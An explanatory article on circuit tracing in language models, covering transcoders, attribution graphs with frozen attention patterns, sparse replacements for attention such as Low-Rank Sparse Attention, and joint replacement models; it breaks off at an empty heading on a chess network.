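# Replacing Both Attention and MLP Layers with Sparse Units for Circuit Tracing

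## Attribution graphs and the attention patterns they hold fixed

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, produces a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. A researcher replaces some of the model's parts with simpler ones, runs a prompt through the modified model, and draws the computation as an attribution graph, in which nodes are joined by weighted arrows that lead from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

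Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, set out the standard version of attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a transformer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers and kept its attention layers. Most work still follows them. Both *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) define attribution graphs using a replacement for the MLPs alone. A few researchers, chiefly the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, have replaced the attention layers too.

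### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. The model then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the last layer, the model converts each vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

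Layers alternate between attention and MLP. An MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector through thousands of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, and the output of one head at position i is

out_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learned in training. A_ij is an entry of the attention pattern: the weight with which position i reads from position j. The pattern itself comes from a separate calculation,

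score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

followed by a softmax, which turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one. The vector W_Q x_i is the query and W_K x_j is the key.

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two parts. The QK computation (query and key) determines where the head reads, and the OV computation (output and value) determines what it moves from there. If the attention weight A_ij is held constant, the OV computation is linear, so doubling x_j doubles its contribution. The QK computation is not linear, because it multiplies one residual stream vector by another and then applies a softmax.

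### Features and transcoders

Individual neurons make poor nodes for the graph because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions that are each active on few inputs and ideally have one meaning. For example, one feature might be active on forms of the word "digital", and another where an acronym is about to follow.

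A transcoder is a tool for finding such features. It is a separate small network, trained to compute an MLP's output from the MLP's input while using only a few features at a time. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, write it as

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

y = W_D z + b_D

The vector x is the MLP's input. Each row of the encoder matrix W_E belongs to one feature and is used to measure how strongly x points in that feature's direction. TopK keeps the K largest results and sets the rest to zero, so only K of the activations in z are nonzero. Other transcoders use a threshold instead of TopK. Each column of the decoder matrix W_D is the vector that one feature writes when it is active. The output y is the sum of these vectors, weighted by the activations, plus a constant, and it approximates the MLP's output. *Latent Planning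 Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features for each MLP in the Qwen-3 family of language models.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Some evidence suggests that this works better for transcoder features than for neurons. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to score, from 1 to 5, how consistent each unit's activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and MLP neurons 2.05. The sample is small, with three raters and one chess model, but the gap is wide.

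Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ. This shortens the graphs, because with ordinary per-layer transcoders, a concept that the model strengthens over several layers appears as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one chain of Copenhagen features was seven steps long, and the CLT collapsed it into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

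A drawback of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is that their causal structure differs from the original model's. If Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another layer by layer, a CLT graph does not show this. CLTs also need more parameters than per-layer transcoders, with roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters for the same number of features in a model with L layers. The rest of the method works with either kind of transcoder.

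### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction of its output gives the full replacement model. Its attention layers still compute their patterns from the residual stream they receive. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model with a CLT of 10 million features. On prompts that the original model completed correctly, but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's top next token matched the original's about half the time. This is substantial agreement for a model with none of its original MLPs, but too little for explaining the original model. Small errors in early layers give later features unfamiliar inputs, and the discrepancy compounds.

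So for each prompt they build a second object, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and, at every layer and position, take the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They add this difference back as a constant vector. From the same run they also keep the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, and treat both as constants. (A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, dividing by a number that depends on the vector itself. That number is the denominator.)

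The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, but only on the prompt it was built for, and changing a word means recomputing all the constants. The exact match is guaranteed by construction, so even a very poor transcoder would achieve it, with larger correction terms. The two models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the agreement declined over further layers.

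What the constants buy is linearity. Take a feature s at position j with activation a_s and decoder vector d_s. Take a second feature t in the next layer, at a later position i, with encoder vector e_t (its row of W_E). Suppose one attention head carries information from j to i. Leaving out the normalisation denominators, which only multiply the result by a constant, the effect of s on t through that head is

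a_s × A_ij × (e_t · W_O W_V d_s)

The bracket contains only learned weights and A_ij is fixed, so the effect is proportional to a_s. As a hypothetical example, if a_s is 4, A_ij is 0.5 and the bracket equals 0.3, then s adds 0.6 to the input of t, and doubling a_s would raise that to 1.2. If the attention pattern could also change, doubling a_s might raise A_ij from 0.5 to 0.8, and the effect would be 1.92 instead. The size of the arrow from s to t would then depend on how much s changed and on every other feature that feeds the same attention score.

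The same reasoning applies to features further apart, which are connected by many routes along the residual stream and through attention heads. Each step in a route multiplies by constants, so every route is linear and so is their sum. Ameisen and colleagues compute this sum by backpropagating from t, with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the denominators. A route through a third feature appears in the graph as two consecutive arrows and does not count towards the arrow from s to t. One backward pass gives all the arrows into one target. Hanna and Ameisen report that computing a complete graph takes seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter model.

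The weights of the edges into a feature add up to exactly the input of its activation function, apart from constant bias terms. The only remaining nonlinearity is the activation function's threshold, which is applied within the node.

The finished graph has nodes for the active features, the token embeddings, the most likely output logits and the errors. Each error node holds the correction vector for one layer and position. Error nodes have arrows to later nodes but none coming in, because nothing in the replacement accounts for where their contents came from. Too many error nodes can make a graph hard to interpret. When Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, Ameisen and colleagues found that nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not trace the refusal back to its source. The replacement score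 and the completeness score measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features rather than error nodes. Raw graphs can have millions of arrows even for short prompts, so researchers prune them to the most influential part before reading them.

### What freezing leaves out

An attribution graph built this way does record information moving between positions, since each arrow includes the OV half of the heads it passes through. The QK half enters only as the constant A_ij. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku:

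"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

After the second "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". This is induction, the completion of a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues had already found attention heads that perform induction in models with only two layers. An induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" because the token before "Sally" was also "Aunt".

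The graph has direct arrows from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit itself. According to the graph, the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. But "visiting" and "sad" were in the prompt too, and the graph doesn't show why the head read from one position and not another. It has no arrows for the features that produced the high attention weight A_ij, at the positions the head reads from and writes to, because it treats A_ij as a constant.

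Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this method. They chose case studies in which attention was not central, and they describe the graphs for many other prompts as "essentially useless". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph led from the token "B" to the answer "B" but omitted the step where the model selected 1945. Their intervention experiments do not address this limitation, because they also hold the attention patterns at their original values.

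The graph also doesn't show which attention heads moved information between features, because each arrow between distant features is a sum over every chain of heads that connects them. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained the attention computation missing from the first graph for this prompt. They wrote each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the reading position and one at the position it reads from. For the heads that carried "Sally" forward, the pairs favored names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier copied "the last token was Aunt" onto the position of "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of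 the relevant heads (between 3 and 10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the attention computation missing from the first graph.

To do this, however, they replaced the transcoders in these graphs with sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features without approximating any layer's computation. Effects that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, so an arrow may hold only for inputs very close to one prompt.

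A joint replacement model uses sparse units in place of the attention layers as well as the MLPs, with the aim of explaining attention while keeping the graph's edges linear. In the OpenMOSS version, the units that replace attention come from Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Each has its own attention pattern, so the graph can show both what a unit moved and which features led it to attend where it did.

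## Sparse units that can stand in for an attention layer

A unit that replaces part of an attention layer can be a node in the same graph as transcoder features only if it has the same form, with a single activation at each position and a single output direction. Its effect on any later feature is then its activation times a constant. Only a few units should be active at each position, because otherwise the graph has too many nodes to read. Attention also moves information between tokens, so the activation has to split into contributions from each earlier position so that we can tell which token an arrow into the unit should start from.

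A model's original heads meet only the last of these requirements. A head's output is a vector with many dimensions (64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, both open language models), so no single number describes how active the head is. Every head also produces a nonzero output at every position.

### Attention superposition

One behaviour often depends on several attention heads, and one head often contributes to several unrelated behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons.

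There is broad evidence that attention heads have several roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examined the ten features to which each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads contributed most, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads had several unrelated roles. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also copy words and complete acronyms.

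He and colleagues measured how far behaviours spread across heads in Pythia-160M. For each sparse attention unit they had trained on the model, they counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of the unit's output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (The main text gives the share spread over several heads as only about 25%, which doesn't fit the breakdown in the appendix.) One unit, which predicts "you" when a phrase containing "you" is repeating, drew almost equally on two heads in layer 5. Both were already among the model's strongest induction heads.

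Another experiment also suggests that attention features are spread across heads. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained two versions of a sparse model of an attention layer, one whose features could each combine several heads and one whose features each had to use a single head. The single-head version typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and asked readers to treat all their results as preliminary. Both estimates of this spread depend on units that researchers fitted to the model, so a different kind of unit might give a different count.

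Attention superposition makes it hard to explain the model's behaviour from the original attention patterns. If the "you" behaviour is spread across two heads, a researcher who wants to know why the model read from an earlier "you" has to explain two patterns. Each pattern also reflects whatever else its head is doing at that position, so a high attention weight on a word may have nothing to do with the "you" behaviour.

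### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest remedy leaves the heads alone and breaks up their combined output. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on z_cat, the outputs of all the heads in a layer at one position, laid end to end. Leaving out a constant, the activation of one feature is

f = ReLU(w · z_cat)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and w is the feature's encoder vector. Since the encoder reads all the heads at once, one feature can gather up a behaviour that several heads share. Cutting w into one slice per head gives each head's contribution to the feature. With the attention patterns held constant, each head's output is itself a sum over source positions, so the activation also splits word by word.

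These features are sparse and mostly interpretable. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 were active at each position, depending on the layer. Kissane and colleagues tested the reconstructions by putting them back into the model and measuring its loss (its prediction error). On their scale, 0% is the loss with the layer's output set to zero and 100% is the loss with the original output. The SAEs scored 76 to 99%. The researchers judged about 80% of a sample of 30 features per layer to be interpretable. Results were weaker on one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, where the SAE scored 75% with 90 active features and the researchers judged 66% of the sampled features interpretable.

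Kissane and colleagues could trace an attention feature back to earlier attention features, but not through the MLPs, because MLPs are nonlinear. In the same year, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) used an approximation to trace through the MLPs in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Working with a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, they treated each MLP neuron's degree of activation as a constant for a given input.

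Ge, Zhu and colleagues, also from the OpenMOSS team, removed the approximation in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They trained SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small and transcoders on its MLPs, with 24,576 features in each. With the attention patterns held constant, every step from one feature to the next is exactly linear. The two kinds of unit performed similarly. Depending on the layer, the attention SAEs explained 69 to 92% of the output variance with 23 to 127 features active on average, and the transcoders explained 73 to 94% with 20 to 95 active.

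One example is the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", an attention feature that promotes single capital letters activates, and the model predicts "M". Most of the feature's activation comes from "M" features at the first "M". One of these supplies 35% and another seven together supply 33%, mainly through a single induction head in layer 5.

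To find out why the head read from the first "M", Ge and colleagues used the original head's query and key matrices to write its attention score as a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues did much the same a year later for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The pairs that contributed most joined a "Web" feature at the reading position to a "previous token was Web" feature at the first "M". This is the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had described in terms of heads rather than features.

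The example is easy to interpret partly because one head contributed most of the effect. The heads that contribute to an SAE feature can change from prompt to prompt. If four heads contribute, a researcher has to decompose four attention scores, each of which includes terms from that head's other behaviours. So the SAE removes attention superposition from the outputs but not from the attention patterns.

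An SAE on the attention output doesn't really replace the attention layer either. It takes the layer's output as its input, so the original heads have to run first. As in the transcoder graphs of Hanna and Ameisen, every edge between positions still goes through the original OV matrices.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried attention SAEs alongside cross-layer transcoders. The resulting graphs showed the layer and position of each attention step, which transcoder-only graphs cannot show. They found this moderately useful, but less so than they had expected. Many of the attention features resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

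### Anthropic's replacement layer and multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues had started with a more ambitious plan to replace the attention layer outright. They trained an attention layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same output from the same input. Each head was supposed to become one interpretable unit with its own pattern.

To push the heads towards simplicity they devised a penalty on each one:

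(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and W_OV combines its value and output matrices. The bars stand for the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and roughly measures how many dimensions the matrix uses.

An example with every singular value set to 1 shows why β has to lie in that range. Ten separate heads can implement ten unrelated skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current word is B, raise C". Each head has a penalty of 1, for a total of 10. One head that implements all ten rules has a norm of 10 in both matrices and a penalty of 100^β. This is more than 10 if β is above 1/2, so the penalty favours splitting the rules across heads.

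Induction, by contrast, should stay in one head. Suppose a head can match on any of ten earlier words and copy any of ten kinds of content. A single head again has a penalty of 100^β. Splitting it into one-dimensional heads takes 100 of them, one for each pairing of a match with something to copy, for a total penalty of 100. If β is below 1, the single head has the lower penalty, so the behaviour is not split.

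The results were "somewhat messy". Some heads in the replacement layer implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that their training setup was poorly optimised. They found it difficult to run large numbers of heads efficiently, and they had many possible loss functions and settings to choose from but no clear measure for comparing them. They think the approach can probably work, though not easily.

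They then built something more modest, the multitoken transcoder. It has an encoder that computes a feature's activation f_j at each source position j, in the same way as an ordinary SAE. Each feature also has a learned list of weights c_h, one for each head of the original layer. These weights mix the original patterns A^h into a pattern for the feature, which carries the activation to position i:

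z_i = Σ_j (Σ_h c_h A^h_ij) f_j

A decoder then multiplies the feature's scalar activation z_i by one fixed vector and adds the result to the output. Each multitoken transcoder feature has a single output direction and a traceable source position. Few features are active at a time, and unlike an SAE feature, each one has a fixed relationship to the original heads.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical weights c_h. Features with the same attention pattern can differ only in the information they move, so a behaviour like induction appears as a cluster of one-dimensional features rather than a single unit.

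The multitoken transcoder is limited because it takes the attention patterns A^h from the original model. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, it could show which mixture of heads carried "Sally" forward, but not why those heads attended there. Of the methods Jermyn and colleagues tried for decomposing attention layers, only the replacement layer could in principle explain that.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

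Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) also replaces the whole layer, but He, Wang and colleagues avoided a penalty on rank by building the simplicity into the architecture. Every unit moves exactly one dimension of information. A unit has an attention pattern, a value vector w_V and an output vector w_O, and it works in three steps. It first computes attention weights in the usual way:

A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i · W_K x_j) / √d

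The vector x_i is the layer's input at position i, and d is the dimension of the queries and keys. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension. Next, the unit reads one number, w_V · x_j, from each position up to and including i, and adds these numbers up with the attention weights:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j)

The result is the unit's activation, z_i. Lorsa then keeps the K largest activations among all the units in the layer at position i and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining unit adds the vector z_i w_O to the output, and training minimises the squared difference between the sum of these vectors and the original layer's output.

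The terms of the sum for z_i are the z-pattern. They show how much of the activation came from each position, which the attention weights alone do not. Suppose a unit at the second "Aunt" gives 60% of its attention to the first token of the text and 40% to "Sally". If w_V · x_j is 0.1 at the first token and 9 at "Sally", the contributions are 0.06 and 3.6, so nearly all of the activation comes from "Sally" even though the first token gets more attention. This difference matters because models commonly attend heavily to the first token whatever the text is about.

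A Lorsa unit thus closely resembles a transcoder feature, with w_V as its encoder and w_O as its decoder. With the attention weights held constant, an earlier feature at position j with activation a_s and decoder vector d_s adds a_s × A_ij × (w_V · d_s) to the unit's activation, and this contribution is linear in a_s. He and colleagues compare Lorsa to a transcoder that reads from many positions, with the attention weights acting as a gate.

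### How independent the units are

He et al. also wanted each unit to have its own low-dimensional queries and keys, but reconstruction became much worse when they reduced d below the dimension of the original heads. Jermyn et al. had a similar problem when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features, and struggled to get the error low with a reasonable number of active features. Computing where to attend seems to take more dimensions than moving one piece of information.

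Giving each of thousands of units its own full-size query and key matrices would take a very large number of parameters, so Lorsa units share these matrices in groups. Each group has 64 units in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each unit then accounts for as many parameters as four vectors the size of the residual stream, two for w_V and w_O and two for its share of the matrices.

| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M, original | Pythia-160M, Lorsa | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa |
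|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or units | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Separate attention patterns | 12 | 96 | 32 | 256 |
| Active at each position | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Parameters | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

The claim that each unit has its own pattern needs qualifying, because the thousands of units in a Pythia layer share only 96 patterns. He and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that a group of units with shared queries and keys is almost identical to an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on its output. In some groups the units have related meanings, as in the clusters that Jermyn and colleagues found, but in others they have no clear connection. An explanation of why one unit attended to a word therefore also applies to up to 127 others, some of them unrelated.

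He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa simply copies the original attention patterns. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its queries and keys were initialised randomly, 11.2% when they started from the original model's and were then trained, and 12.4% when they were frozen at the original values. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something the original patterns lack. But the gain is only about one percentage point, so the original patterns are enough for most of the reconstruction. The stronger reason for learning new patterns is that a single unit can then represent a behaviour that several heads share.

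### Reconstruction and interpretability

Lorsa generally reconstructs attention outputs less accurately than an SAE on the same layer, partly because its task is harder. An SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, whereas Lorsa has to compute the layer's output from the layer's input. In a joint graph, whatever Lorsa fails to reconstruct goes into error nodes.

He and colleagues also found that most Lorsa units were inactive after training, despite a search for better settings. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces part of this to initialisation. Attention outputs occupy only a small part of the residual stream's dimensions, and units that start in random directions mostly point outside it. Initialising each group of units within the dimensions that one original head uses, with that head's queries and keys, sharply reduced the number of dead parameters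 and improved the reconstruction. OpenMOSS's documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, now recommends this kind of initialisation.

He and colleagues compared the interpretability of Lorsa units and attention SAE features in Pythia-160M. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write an explanation of each unit from the texts that activated it most, then use that explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on other texts. They ran the test on activations and on source positions. Out of 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6, the SAE scored higher in 3, and 15 showed no significant difference. Each group contained only 100 units, so the ties don't establish that the two are equally interpretable, but Lorsa units don't seem noticeably harder to interpret.

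In Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa units bring information about the first number in the prompt "36+62=" to the last position. One responds to numbers between 27 and 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more units do the same for 62. In a graph, an original head would show only that the model attended to the number, not the separate conditions.

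Lorsa replaces one layer at a time, so no single unit can capture a behaviour that the model spreads over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that such spreading is common. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. In a graph built from Lorsa units, a behaviour spread over layers would appear as several nodes, like the chains of near-identical features that per-layer transcoders produce.

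He and colleagues made a first attempt at using Lorsa alongside transcoders in a two-layer transformer. They obtained a clear attribution graph for induction but found no graphs that involved transcoder features, which they attributed to the model's limited abilities. In the conference version, published under the same title, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their attempt to make a toy transformer fully sparse revealed "clean global circuits". Induction in two-layer models was already well understood, so recovering it is a useful check on the method but gives little evidence about behaviours in which attention and MLPs depend on each other. Testing such behaviours required a larger model with both kinds of layer replaced.

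## Building one model from sparse attention units and transcoders

A joint replacement model contains one Lorsa module and one transcoder for every layer of the original model. To build one, researchers run the original model on a large dataset and record the inputs and outputs of each attention layer and each MLP. They use these recordings to train the sparse replacements, a Lorsa module for each attention layer and a transcoder for each MLP, then connect them through the residual stream. OpenMOSS researchers have done this for a chess network and for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba.

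### Training the replacements

The recordings come from the original model running normally, with nothing replaced. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, the attention layer adds its output to give m = x + Attn(x), and the MLP then reads m. (Both also normalise their inputs, which the formulas here leave out.) Training minimises two separate errors, one for the Lorsa module L and one for the transcoder T:

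‖L(x) − Attn(x)‖²

‖T(m) − MLP(m)‖²

A transcoder works on one position at a time, so researchers can shuffle positions from many documents together. This makes training batches more varied, because positions within one document tend to have similar activations. A Lorsa module needs whole sequences, because its output at one position depends on earlier positions. He and colleagues sampled 800 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public text collection, and cut the texts to 256 tokens for Pythia-160M and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their Pythia units were therefore not trained on any examples of a head reading from more than 256 tokens back.

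Neither error depends on the other or on any other layer, so researchers can train each module separately. Qwen3-1.7B, with 28 layers, needs 56 training runs, two per layer, which can take place on different machines. They can also retrain one module without changing the rest.

### Full and local replacement

In the full replacement model, each layer turns its residual stream x into the next layer's x′ in two steps:

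m = L(x) + x

x′ = T(m) + m

Only the embeddings, the normalisation steps and the final conversion to logits remain from the original model. Lorsa units compute their queries and keys from a residual stream that earlier replacements have distorted. An error in an early layer can therefore change which token positions a later unit reads from, as well as how much information it moves.

Local replacement works as it does for MLPs alone, except that every layer and position has two correction vectors, Attn(x) − L(x) and MLP(m) − T(m). Adding them back restores x and m exactly. Each sparse unit then has the activation it would have reading from the original model, so one run of the original model is enough to find all the active units.

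With the extra corrections, a Qwen3-1.7B graph can have 56 error nodes per token, compared with 28 when only the MLPs are replaced. In a transcoder-only graph, the original attention heads still move all the information between positions, and the graph can trace it back to its source. In a joint graph, any information that Lorsa fails to move ends up in an error node, with no record of which token it came from.

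Lin and colleagues, who built the chess system, kept the original network running instead of using either version. They subtracted one unit's output from the residual stream and measured how much the activations of later units changed. The sparse units determined only what to subtract and what to measure.

### What separate training leaves unoptimised

Separate training doesn't prepare the modules to work together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches one MLP's output) from replacement (how closely the whole modified model matches the original's predictions). The two training errors above only measure reconstruction. A Lorsa module in the eleventh layer was trained on the original model's residual streams, but in the full replacement model it receives one that 20 earlier modules have altered.

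Squared error also penalises mistakes in all directions equally, although some affect the model's predictions much more than others. For example, in an experiment on Qwen3-8B in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of layers 8 and 26 had almost the same normalised error (0.285 and 0.281), but inserting the first raised the model's loss by 0.0026 and inserting the second raised it by 0.0013. Training the modules on the final predictions could prioritise the errors that affect those predictions most. However, the modules might then reach the right predictions through a different computation from the original model's, and the graph would explain the wrong computation.

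Separate training also gives every module a fixed number of active units, K, whether its layer is easy or hard to approximate. *Cross-Layer TopK* tested a budget shared across layers in cross-layer transcoders, so some layers could use more features than others. With the same total of 360 active features per token, sharing the budget raised the replacement score by only 0.04 and the completeness score by only 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts. A budget shared between Lorsa and the transcoders might help more, since attention and MLP layers may differ more in difficulty than two MLPs do, but it would require training the modules together.

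Separate training also doesn't encourage the modules to use the same features. If a transcoder writes "this is a name" along one direction and the next Lorsa module has learned slightly different directions for kinds of names, the transcoder's feature will connect weakly to many Lorsa units. Each module would still have a low error, but the graph would be harder to read.

### Using cross-layer transcoders instead

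Lin and colleagues use per-layer transcoders, and the Qwen3-1.7B release is also organised layer by layer. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) would fit into the same structure. If a CLT feature reads in layer 3 and a Lorsa unit sits in layer 10, the unit reads the sum of the vectors the feature writes in layers 3 to 9, so the graph needs only one arrow between them.

Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would still leave chains of attention units, because each Lorsa module covers only one layer. In the chess network, for example, Lin and colleagues found Lorsa units in layers 1, 7 and 8 that all carry information about the same bishop to the square it controls. A CLT would also leave the problem of distorted inputs unsolved. Training a CLT optimises all the MLP reconstructions together, but its features still read from the original model's residual stream.

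The main drawback of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is its size. With 16,384 features per layer in a model like Qwen3-1.7B, per-layer transcoders have 28 decoder matrices and about 0.9 billion decoder parameters, while a CLT has 406 matrices and about 13.6 billion parameters. Training a CLT also requires activations from all the layers at once. This is feasible for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports that a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours to train on eight H100 GPUs.

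### Dead units and subspace initialisation

Dead units, which never activate, are a persistent problem in sparse replacements for attention. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, by Junxuan Wang and colleagues at OpenMOSS, counts a feature as dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens. On layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, 76% of features were dead in an SAE trained on the attention output, compared with 0.06% in one trained on the residual stream. Both SAEs had 32,768 features, with 64 active per token.

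Wang and colleagues link this to the shape of the data. They measure how many dimensions a set of activation vectors really uses with its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Each p_k is one singular value of the activation matrix divided by the sum of all the singular values, so it is the share of the total spread along one direction. Vectors that spread equally along four directions have an effective rank of 4. If 97% of the spread is along one direction and 1% is along each of the other three, the effective rank is about 1.2.

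In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the attention output has an effective rank of about 2,500, or roughly 60% of the maximum. MLP outputs and the residual stream are at around 90%. The attention output's rank is lower partly because the heads' outputs overlap and the output matrix compresses them further. Wang and colleagues' appendix includes exceptions to this pattern, although they describe it as universal. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, for example, the attention output had an effective rank of 1,122, higher than the residual stream's 990.

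Units usually start in random directions. If attention outputs barely vary along a unit's direction, its activation will tend to be small, and TopK will rarely select it. Training only adjusts the units that TopK selects, so the unit may never move to a better direction. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved. Effective rank can't be the only factor. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has nearly the same effective rank in layers 7 and 15, yet SAEs with 16,384 features and 32 active had 1.6% dead features in layer 7 and 27% in layer 15.

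Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the units in directions that the data uses. For an SAE, they find the 768 directions along which the attention output varies most and project the random starting directions onto them. The version for Lorsa also uses the original heads:

1. Divide the units into equal groups, one per original head. With 32,768 units and the 32 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, each group has 1,024 units.
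2. Find the directions in the layer's input that the head's value matrix picks up most strongly, and set each unit's value vector w_V to a random combination of them.
3. Pass w_V through the head's own value and output matrices to get the unit's output vector, w_O = W_O W_V w_V. The unit then starts out writing what the head would write in response to the direction it reads.
4. Copy the head's query and key matrices, so that the unit also starts with the head's attention pattern.

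In an SAE with 32,768 features and 50 active per token, trained on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the initialisation cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. The normalised error fell only from 0.334 to 0.317, so reviving almost half of the features recovered little of what the SAE had missed. An auxiliary loss, a common alternative that trains dead features directly, left 55 dead with an error of 0.322. The same initialisation with a random subspace made training worse, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters.

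The evidence that the Lorsa version also helps comes from only one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues also found that the approach stops helping SAEs if training begins with many active features and gradually reduces the number, apparently because the features drift out of the useful directions early in training.

Starting from the original heads may make the units less useful for circuit tracing. Each group begins as a sparse copy of one head, but a main reason for using Lorsa is to find behaviours that several heads share. Training can move units away from this starting point, but dead-unit counts and reconstruction error don't measure whether it does.

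### The chess network

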